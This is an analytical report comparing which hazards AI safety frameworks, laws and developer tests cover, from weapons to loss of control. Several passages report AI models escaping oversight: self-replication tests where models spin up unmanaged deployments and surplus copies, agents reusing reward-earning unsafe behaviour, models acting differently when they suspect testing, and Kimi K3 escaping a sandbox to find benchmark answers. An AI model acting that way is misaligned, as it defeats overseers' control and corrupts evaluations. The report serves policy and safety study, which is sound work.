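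The code differs most from American practice on manipulation. OpenAI could leave persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework by applying its own definition of severe harm, but a developer that follows the code has to assess manipulation anyway.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix to the code suggests areas to examine, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and economic security, as well as illegal, hateful, radicalising or false content. Much of this also appears in the Chinese texts, but Chinese providers test for all 31 risks regardless of scale, whereas European developers consider whether a harm is large enough to be systemic.

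### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute by one of these routes:

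- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These numbers are far lower than the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which are thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California's law but not under OpenAI's voluntary definition.

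The routes exclude some harms that are large enough to meet the thresholds. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malware, chooses hospitals as targets and directs each stage of the attack, which destroys $2 billion of equipment and data. On a literal reading, the cyberattack route would not apply because a person was in charge throughout, though a court might interpret "meaningful" oversight differently. By contrast, OpenAI's High threshold for cyber offence clearly covers a model that makes attacks like this easier to scale, whoever directs them.

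SB 53 also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles an uplift test, since harm from a model that only repeats a textbook does not count. The law does not list manipulation as a separate way a model can cause harm. It applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a model that reached the same abilities with less computation would not be covered.

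The legislature left developers to define the levels of ability that would create a catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework that explains their thresholds, but two companies can set different thresholds and both comply.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar list. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and the damage threshold at the same $1 billion. It covered harm caused through CBRN weapons or through serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Neither state's list includes discrimination, false information or political content.

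### South Korea and the UAE

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, focuses on "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. It lists ten fields: energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear materials and facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree.

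This list names places where AI could do harm but doesn't specify the harm. A hospital's AI system might give a wrong diagnosis, treat some patients unfairly or fail during a cyberattack, and all three would fall under healthcare. The entry on nuclear facilities concerns their safe operation, so it gives no reason to test whether a chatbot could help someone build a bomb.

The act places a separate duty on developers of very large models, with a computing threshold that the government set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. The duty could cover weapons or loss of control, but the act names neither. Naver's newer framework closely follows the act's provisions on high-impact AI and also lists neither hazard.

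The UAE appears to have no general AI law and no official text that requires developers to assess any frontier hazard. The government's 2024 charter on AI sets out twelve principles, including safety, human oversight, privacy and the avoidance of algorithmic bias, but they are too general to establish which dangers a developer should test for. G42's thresholds for biological weapons and cyber offence therefore go beyond what Emirati AI policy calls for. However, the country's 2021 cybercrime law punishes spreading false rumours and material that disturbs public order online, whether or not AI produced it.

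### How developers answer with a second document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines EU and Californian wording in its definition of loss of control. The first half, about being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model", follows the EU code. The second half uses California's wording to add autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

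The two OpenAI documents cover the same hazards to different degrees:

| Hazard | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | Under study |
| Cyber offence | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI research automation | Threshold | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Under study | Threshold, mostly exploratory |
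| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Under study |

The biggest change is in loss of control, where OpenAI describes three tiers. A model in the second tier matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably escape detection, even when overseers monitor its written reasoning. A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, but they are more specific than the Preparedness Framework's research categories on autonomy and sandbagging.

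OpenAI lists manipulation under its own heading but sets no tiers for it. The company says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess this risk, and that watching for influence operations after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. It gave a similar reason for leaving persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's version of California's casualty test also leaves out serious injuries and refers only to more than 50 fatalities. A chemical release that killed ten people and seriously injured hundreds would therefore meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's. The practical effect may be small, because OpenAI gives the figure as one example of severe harm.

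Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. It covers CBRN threats, sabotage, loss of control and cyber offence, the last of which fills a gap in Anthropic's voluntary policy. The compliance framework does not show how the company treats AI research automation as a distinct threshold.

These documents apply to fewer models than they may seem to. OpenAI applies its compliance framework to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around oversight. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework can go beyond current law and does not depend on a legal computing threshold.

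### Content harms outside China

Many of the harms on China's list are familiar elsewhere. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced a draft of the standard, described algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as widely recognised internationally. It contrasted them with guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

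American developers cover much of the same material in their usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid using their models for child sexual abuse material, incitement to violence, fraud or election interference, among other things. NVIDIA goes further by including unlawful discrimination at scale in its frontier risk assessment, and the frameworks of G42, Naver and Samsung also cover some content harms. Content harms are therefore a general concern, but they appear in different documents, which different parties can enforce.

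The United States also has rules on political content in AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order applies to government purchases, so companies can still sell any model to the public, whereas Chinese providers must follow their government's political content rules when they offer a public service.

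The rules differ in how they treat false information. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells thousands of people that a bank is about to fail, and they rush to withdraw their money. In China this could count as false and harmful information, which the provider should have tested for, however weak its model. Under the EU code it might be harmful manipulation if someone had used the chatbot to target depositors. If the chatbot had made a mistake, the developer would have to judge whether false content was a systemic risk. California's definition would not apply even if losses passed $1 billion, because the chatbot had not helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control.

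The most distinctive Chinese entries protect the state itself. An accurate answer could still harm "the national image", so improving a model's factual reliability would not obviously solve the problem. The EU code, SB 53 and the Korean act contain no comparable offence. Sheehan and Singer consider control over politically sensitive content the main driver of China's binding AI regulations, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns. They expect that priority to last even as officials pay more attention to weapons and loss of control.

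The Frontier Model Forum claims that culture shapes how countries see the risks outside frontier frameworks. That fits these political entries well, but it fits discrimination, privacy and false information much less well, since Chinese regulators, the EU code and American companies all list them.

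## Counting the hazards across documents

Eleven of the twelve frontier safety policies that companies had published by December 2025 cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover cyber offence. No other hazard appears in more than half of the policies. These totals come from METR's table of the threats in each policy, and they change considerably depending on what counts as coverage.

### A count from METR's table

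METR compared nine American policies with those of G42, Naver and Cohere. It listed each policy's "covered threat models", mostly under the company's own headings. In the table below, the first count includes every policy whose entry lists the hazard, and the second includes only policies that set a capability threshold for it.

| Hazard | Policies that name it | Policies with a threshold for it | Policies that drop out |
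|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 8 | Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Cyber offence | 10 | 7 | Anthropic, NVIDIA, xAI |
| AI research automation | 6 | 6 | None |
| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 | 1 | Naver, xAI |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 | 1 | NVIDIA |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | None |

Cohere's policy is the only one that names neither biological nor chemical weapons. It lists malware among malicious uses, so the count for cyber offence could rise to eleven on a generous reading.

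Anthropic, NVIDIA and xAI are missing from the cyber row for different reasons. Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations in version 2.2 of its policy, which described them as needing more investigation. NVIDIA sets no capability thresholds for any hazard. xAI relied on its models refusing to help with attacks, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks.

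That leaves OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Magic and G42. METR separately finds capability thresholds of some kind in nine policies. Removing Anthropic and xAI, whose thresholds concern other hazards, leaves the same seven. The count is still approximate because Magic describes its levels as illustrative.

xAI also drops out of two other rows because its limits apply to how a system behaves, such as how often it answers dangerous questions, and not to what a model is able to do. METR accepts these limits as thresholds. On that reading, nine policies have a threshold for biological or chemical weapons and two have one for loss of control.

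Ten policies name cyber offence, and seven of them set a threshold for it, meaning they say how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Six policies name AI research automation, and all six set a threshold. Counting only policies with thresholds therefore narrows the gap between the two hazards from four policies to one.

METR's table includes cyber operations for Anthropic, which was still investigating them, but omits the Research Categories that OpenAI was also studying. Including those categories would raise the count for autonomous replication from one to two and the count for loss of control from three to four.

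Broader headings have an even larger effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, found that most frameworks focus on CBRN weapons, cyber offence and advanced autonomous behaviour. The table fits this finding on autonomy only if AI research automation, loss of control and autonomous replication count as one hazard. Eight of the twelve policies name at least one of the three, but no single hazard related to autonomy appears in more than six.

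### Longer lists and better frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which its researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if it addresses the subject to the highest possible standard. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency. They read only the frameworks, not the reports that companies publish about individual models. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

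Companies that named more hazards did not reliably score higher. Google DeepMind has five entries in METR's table, more than any other company, and scored 20%. OpenAI has three and scored 33%. NVIDIA has four and scored 16%, while G42 has two and scored 24%. G42's score warrants some caution because the researchers disclose that they belonged to SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied at 75% on one criterion, how well a framework covers the risks already known from research. OpenAI matched Google DeepMind despite its shorter list because the researchers gave it credit for its Research Categories. Their measure was therefore closer to "under study or better" than METR's was.

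Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left hazards out. In most other cases, an outsider cannot tell whether a company considered a hazard and rejected it or never considered it. Cohere scored only 10%, but it openly rejects nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks because it considers research into their likelihood immature.

The Future of Life Institute takes a different approach in its July 2026 index of nine companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Staff summarise each company's hazards in prose. Expert reviewers then weigh the evidence as they see fit and give each company one overall grade for safety frameworks, with no separate grade for its list of hazards. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba share a single entry on risk identification because none has a framework. Yet DeepSeek received an F for safety frameworks and the other two received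 a D-, so the grades must depend on something other than which hazards the companies name.

### Hazards that are on nobody's list

In the scoring study, companies scored lowest on commitments to look for unknown risks. Nine of the twelve scored 0%, and Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for emerging ones. The criterion requires open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of harms to check. The EU's code of practice also calls for open-ended testing by developers.

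OpenAI's commitment was stronger in the first version of its framework, which set up a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk and adding them to the list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives version 2 a score of 0%.

The same score seems too harsh for Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designs new tests when they find any. These workshops can reveal hazards missing from the list, though they are not open-ended testing and may miss surprises that only appear when someone uses the model. Google DeepMind makes a vaguer promise to keep assessing whether other areas could pose severe risks, without naming a method.

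Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, found a similar weakness, though they did not score the frameworks. They compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards such as ISO 31000. The standards set out procedures for identifying foreseeable risks, including their sources, possible events and likely victims, whereas the frameworks usually start from a list of risks that the company has already chosen.

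Developers could not simply adopt the standards instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most AI-specific standards predate frontier AI and deal with systems built for narrow tasks. Ziosi and colleagues also found that the standards' recommended techniques for identifying risks have had little testing on frontier models.

Because of the preset lists, agreement between frameworks is also weaker evidence that the shared hazards matter most. Companies that start from each other's lists will agree even if those lists are incomplete.

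### The comparison with 2026 versions

Three of METR's twelve companies have since changed which hazards they name. Under the same counting rule, the number of policies that name biological or chemical weapons falls from eleven to ten, and the number that name cyber offence falls from ten to nine. The count rises from six to seven for AI research automation and from three to four for loss of control. The counts for manipulation and replication stay the same.

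Anthropic removed cyber operations from its framework and added sabotage by AI systems, which counts as loss of control. Meta added loss of control, with AI research automation as one route to it. Both companies' changes are visible from comparing the Future of Life Institute's 2025 and 2026 summaries. The second version of Naver's framework names neither biochemical weapons nor loss of control.

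The next table leaves out Cohere, which is Canadian, and adds Samsung and version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. It covers only voluntary frameworks, not compliance documents. T means the document sets a threshold for the hazard, S means the hazard is under study, M means the document only mentions it, and a dash means the document seems to have no entry for it.

| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | NVIDIA | Magic | G42 | Naver | Samsung | Shanghai |
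|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | T | T | T | T | T | T | S | M | T | T | – | – | T |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | – | S | T | S | T | T | M | M | – | M | – | – | – |
| Cyber offence | – | T | T | T | T | T | S | M | T | T | – | – | T |
| AI research automation | T | T | T | T | T | T | – | – | T | – | – | – | – |
| Loss of control | T | S | T | T | – | – | S | – | – | M | – | – | T |
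| Autonomous replication | – | S | M | – | – | – | – | – | T | – | – | – | S |
| Harmful manipulation | – | – | T | – | – | – | – | M | – | M | – | – | T |
| Content and social-stability harms | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | M | – | M | S | S | – |

The columns for Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic and G42 rest on texts from 2024 and 2025, so later revisions could change some cells.

Several cells required judgement. Hazards that xAI tests for or limits through behaviour count as under study. G42 and Magic have thresholds for biological weapons but not chemical ones. Meta gets an S for nuclear and radiological weapons because, according to the Future of Life Institute, it lists them as an emerging field for evaluation. Meta's fraud scenario stays under cyber offence, where Meta put it. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" counts only as AI research automation, though some of the abilities it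 describes could also contribute to loss of control.

The Shanghai column is the hardest to code. Its red and yellow lines work much like thresholds, so they count as T. Self-replication gets an S because the laboratory tests for it but version 2.0 has no separate heading for it. AI research automation gets a dash because the laboratory's tests for "uncontrolled AI research" concern models with hidden aims.

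### Which hazards recur in which places

Documents from the United States, China and the Emirates all cover biological or chemical weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only biological or chemical weapons and cyber offence have a threshold in all three places. The Emirati company G42 mentions loss of control and manipulation but sets no threshold for either.

South Korea's current frameworks name none of these hazards, so no row of the table has an entry from all four places. However, Naver has reissued its 2024 framework without explaining whether the older version still applies. If it does, biological or chemical weapons and loss of control appear in all four places. Cyber offence would not clearly qualify, because the 2024 version has no entry for it and mentions cyberattacks only among the subjects of a public testing challenge. Manipulation would still be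 missing from South Korea.

Content harms have almost the opposite distribution. They are the only category that Naver and Samsung cover, and G42 and NVIDIA mention them. China covers them in its binding rules for generative AI, not in the Shanghai framework. If those rules are counted, content harms are the only category that current documents from all four places cover. This result is awkward for the Frontier Model Forum, which left most of these harms out of its taxonomy on cultural grounds. It is also fragile, because for the United States it depends on NVIDIA's entry for discrimination.

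AI research automation is the hazard most distinctive to the American frameworks. Seven of the nine set a threshold for it, and none of the other four documents does. The nearest equivalent is in China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns about AI speeding up its own improvement. Autonomous replication appears only in the American documents and the Shanghai framework.

Seven American frameworks include nuclear and radiological weapons, and G42's only mentions them. The Shanghai framework leaves them out, but China's official framework names nuclear weapons, so the omission is weak evidence that Chinese institutions don't recognise the danger.

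### Different thresholds under the same letter

Amazon and OpenAI both have a T for biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search. If a free rival model already gives novices as much help with a known weapon as a new model does, the new model could still cross OpenAI's High threshold, but Amazon could argue that it stays below Amazon's threshold. Amazon's baseline also rises each time anyone releases a more capable model.

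The cyber row contains an even wider range. Magic's level covers a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws at least tenfold. It also covers one that gives a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure with three months' work and $1 million of computing. An outsider could at least try to test a model against these figures, but Google DeepMind's cyber threshold contains none.

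Even two thresholds from the same company may represent different amounts of risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a framework's tiers are comparable across hazards, because developers rarely connect them to a likelihood or a severity. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to less than one in a billion flight hours, so engineers can compare an engine fault with a software fault. The frameworks provide no such way to compare a High rating for cyber offence with a High rating for biological weapons.

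Summaries can also overstate what a framework covers. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's weapons thresholds as "CBRN", although the current policy's rows cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who coded the policy from that summary would wrongly record a nuclear threshold for Anthropic.

### Few documents and different kinds of text

The United States supplies nine of the thirteen columns, South Korea two, and China and the Emirates one each. With so few documents, a missing hazard may reflect one company's products more than its country. For example, two of the nine American frameworks leave out AI research automation, so a single Emirati framework would omit it about 22% of the time even if Emirati developers were exactly like American ones. G42's omission is therefore weak evidence of an Emirati view. The Korean results are just as sensitive to one company, because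 Naver's one revision removed every frontier hazard from the Korean columns.

A letter can also stand for either a promise or advice. Nine documents have a T for biological or chemical weapons. Eight are companies' statements about their own models, and the ninth, the Shanghai framework, recommends what other developers should do. If only companies' own commitments are counted, China has no thresholds, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have no frameworks.

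Including compliance documents would change the table in the other direction. Anthropic's compliance document covers cyber offence, and the Future of Life Institute notes that its March 2026 edition added harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also covers manipulation. Adding both documents would raise the count for cyber offence from ten to eleven and the count for manipulation from four to six. Manipulation looks rare in the table partly because these two companies address it in documents they write for regulators, which the table excludes.

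Counting written commitments also means assuming that companies keep them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results.

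## What developers test

Developers mostly test for the hazards they name in their frameworks, but not always. Anthropic tests its models for cyber offence and influence campaigns, although its framework has no threshold for either. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested seven areas in July 2025 and five in February 2026. Moonshot, which seems to have no framework, measured its newest model's hacking ability and changed the training to reduce it.

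### Shanghai AI Laboratory's first round

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which the laboratory published in July 2025, reports eleven experiments on 18 models. Eight models came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, nine from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, one from Mistral, and none from the laboratory itself. American developers consider their own test results when deciding whether to release a model, but none of these companies had to act on the laboratory's ratings.

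The table shows the zone the laboratory gave in each area, with green the safest and red the most dangerous.

| Area | Result in July 2025 | Tested again in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Yes |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
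| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | Yes, with new tests |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes, on the 2025 models |
| Collusion | No rating | No |

Persuasion was the only area where the laboratory firmly placed most models in the yellow zone. Among the large American developers, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for this hazard. The others may underrate it, but the Shanghai yellow line may also be easy to cross. The laboratory counts any significant shift in the opinions of a person or another model, including the kind a good newspaper column can produce.

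The laboratory rated all the models green for cyber offence because none had crossed the yellow line. But it found that newer models were gradually getting lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

### The second round, in February 2026

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese and five American. It still lists biological and chemical risks and collusion as hazards but has no new results for them. The laboratory says it updated its tests because of more capable models, the spread of autonomous agents, newly recognised types of risk and the growing use of open models. These reasons don't explain why it left biological and chemical risks and collusion out of the update.

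A shift in focus to agents might explain why the biology tests are missing, since they mostly involve answering questions and correcting written procedures. It would not explain why the collusion tests are missing, since collusion requires several agents. The gap matters more for biology, because the laboratory had said it needed deeper work there before it could draw firm conclusions.

#### Cyber offence and persuasion

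The laboratory added 17 harder scenarios to its cyber offence tests, for a total of 32. In separate hacking exercises, models solved easy and medium problems but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own errors. The laboratory concluded that the threat from advanced autonomous attacks remained low. This conclusion was soon out of date, because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical later the same year.

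Ten of the new models also took part in persuasion tests, in which one model tried to change another's opinion. Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations. The laboratory then trained two Alibaba models to resist persuasion, which reduced the average shift in their opinions by 62% and 49%. These results relate only indirectly to Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns people's beliefs and behaviour.

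#### Deception and uncontrolled research

In the new deception experiment, researchers mixed flawed examples into a model's training data, then checked its honesty on unrelated subjects. Flawed examples making up 1% to 5% of the data were enough to make the model less honest, and cleaning the data only partly solved the problem. The experiment comes close to the framework's accident class, because a developer could cause the same damage unintentionally. It doesn't show how honest the models on sale are.

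To assess the risk of uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory studied agents that keep memories and build their own tools. Some gradually began to behave unsafely as they reused whatever had earned high rewards, and written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Agents that changed their own instructions after reading Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not become less safe. Attacks on them succeeded somewhat less often afterwards, possibly because 38% of the top posts on Moltbook discussed safety or attacks.

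As in July, none of these experiments bears on the American thresholds for AI research automation.

#### Self-replication

In the self-replication test, a model ran as a service on a cluster of servers, and its task was to keep the service available while an automated process removed copies of the model to free up resources. The model could add copies to its existing deployment (the group of copies that the cluster managed together), but the process would keep removing them. It could also set up a separate deployment that the process couldn't reach, which the laboratory counted as an escape.

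The laboratory ran this test on 21 variants of the 2025 models. Eighteen launched a new copy at least once, but only seven ever escaped. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Launched a new copy | Escaped to a separate deployment | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
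| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Every rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten runs per model, so the gap between 70% and 40% could easily be chance. A high escape rate is also better evidence of skill than of a drive to survive, because the instructions told the model to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and a competent system administrator might well have set up a separate deployment too.

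The last column is probably more worrying, since the task didn't require so many copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most surplus copies of any model, though it usually failed to escape. But all of this happened inside one cluster, which is far short of what OpenAI's research category describes.

The 13 newer models were not given this test, so the February results do not cover self-replication in GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. The laboratory also acknowledges that a determined attacker might get more capability out of the models than its testers did, and that in some areas it relies on benchmark scores because it has no full uplift studies.

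### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI's monitoring platform, launched in November 2025, compares Chinese and American models on the same tests. It gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index in each of four areas. In the year before the platform's first report, the highest risk index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*.

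Results varied among developers from the same country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks. xAI's Grok, an American model family, had the sharpest increase for loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply for biological risks.

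Biology had the most troubling combination of results. Four models outperformed human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, plausibly the skill a novice most lacks. Yet only 15% of models refused more than four fifths of the questions in one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than one fifth.

Safety scores based on refusals probably flatter open-weight models, since users can train them to stop refusing.

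For loss of control, the first report relied heavily on MASK, the honesty test that xAI used for its numerical limit. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and the 30% that scored below 50 would probably have failed even xAI's loose limit. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or intentions, though an honest model could still be hard to shut down.

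Concordia AI has continued to run the platform. Its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 on 19 July, and an update on 12 August reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests between versions may account for some of the increase. Concordia AI had released no further update by the end of October.

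Official bodies in China test models too. The state research institute CAICT found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, according to AI Safety in China.

### G42's leaderboard

G42's public leaderboard scores models on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Scores for other companies' models would help G42 find the safe reference models that its framework relies on, but only if the scores are recent. It is unclear whether G42 still updates the leaderboard.

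### Hazards in American system cards

American developers usually report their tests in a system card, a document published alongside a new model. The Frontier Model Forum, describing mainly its own members' practices, says that assessments typically cover CBRN weapons, sophisticated cyber operations and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. Manipulation of the public is not on this list, which suggests that Google DeepMind's threshold for it is still unusual. This general description does not show what OpenAI tested in GPT-6.2 or what Google DeepMind tested in Gemini 4.

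Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the card's order, so readers can see which tests Anthropic ties to its Responsible Scaling Policy and which it reports elsewhere.

| Hazard | Anthropic's framework | Where the system card covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold | Evaluations under the policy |
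| AI research automation | Threshold | Evaluations under the policy, with a report from METR |
| Loss of control | Threshold | Evaluations under the policy |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Separate chapter |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Chapter on the safety of agents, under influence campaigns |

Anthropic measures cyber offence and also takes it into account when releasing models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says anyone can use Fable because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore treats the two hazards much alike at release, though only biology has a threshold in its framework. The framework alone is a poor guide to how much priority the company gives cyber offence.

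Tests outside the framework can also change its risk ratings. In the card for the previous version, 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A company that never ran such evaluations would have missed this evidence about loss of control.

#### Measuring loss of control

No single score can settle whether people could lose control of a model, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument based on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment would very likely have been noticed. Anthropic supports the latter with its experience of earlier models and audits of the current ones.

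Audits are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that in 43% of transcripts, awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's card for the model for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audits would understate the danger, and the 43% figure alone doesn't show whether it did.

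A model may behave differently in a test than in use, which affects the evidence on some hazards more than others. A model that writes a working attack during a test has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test. Good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence, because it may not continue in use. Cyber results that show a danger are therefore easier to trust than loss-of-control results that show none.

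### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. During development, the company noticed that the model was steadily improving at finding and exploiting security flaws, although the company had not intended this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage where a model learns by trial and error. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

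It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it had to make the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
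| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate of Moonshot's model, from 9.5% to 19%. Without the removal, the model had gained 57 percentage points over K3 in this ability, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the gain.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, while the released version falls just below it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports these figures.

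This rule compares a model with its competitors and sets no level of hacking ability that is too dangerous to release. Moonshot also argued that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Amazon's baseline for biological weapons works similarly.

Moonshot does not appear to have published a safety framework. Baptista, Constantin and Maier all describe the release without mentioning one. Moonshot did state a principle and publish a comparison with and without the safeguard, which is more than some companies with frameworks do for their models. It has not promised to do either again for its next model.

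Its motives are also hard to separate. Fear of misuse is a sufficient explanation, since nobody can recall an open model. But a week before the release, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. K3 had also drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing hacking material might make such an escape harder, but it would not obviously stop the model from trying.

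British and American government institutes had already evaluated K3's cyber ability in July, using tests that included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). These scores cannot be compared with K3.1 Pro's 81%, which comes from Moonshot's own benchmark.

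### Priorities and unpublished tests

Testing requires money and expert time, so what a developer chooses to test is some evidence of what it worries about. The evidence is stronger when the developer acts on the result, as Moonshot did, or restricts access, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But developers also test what is easy to score. A computer can check whether a cyberattack worked, whereas a proper study of biological uplift needs novices, a laboratory and a harmless substitute for the pathogen. This difference probably explains some of the attention to cyber offence.

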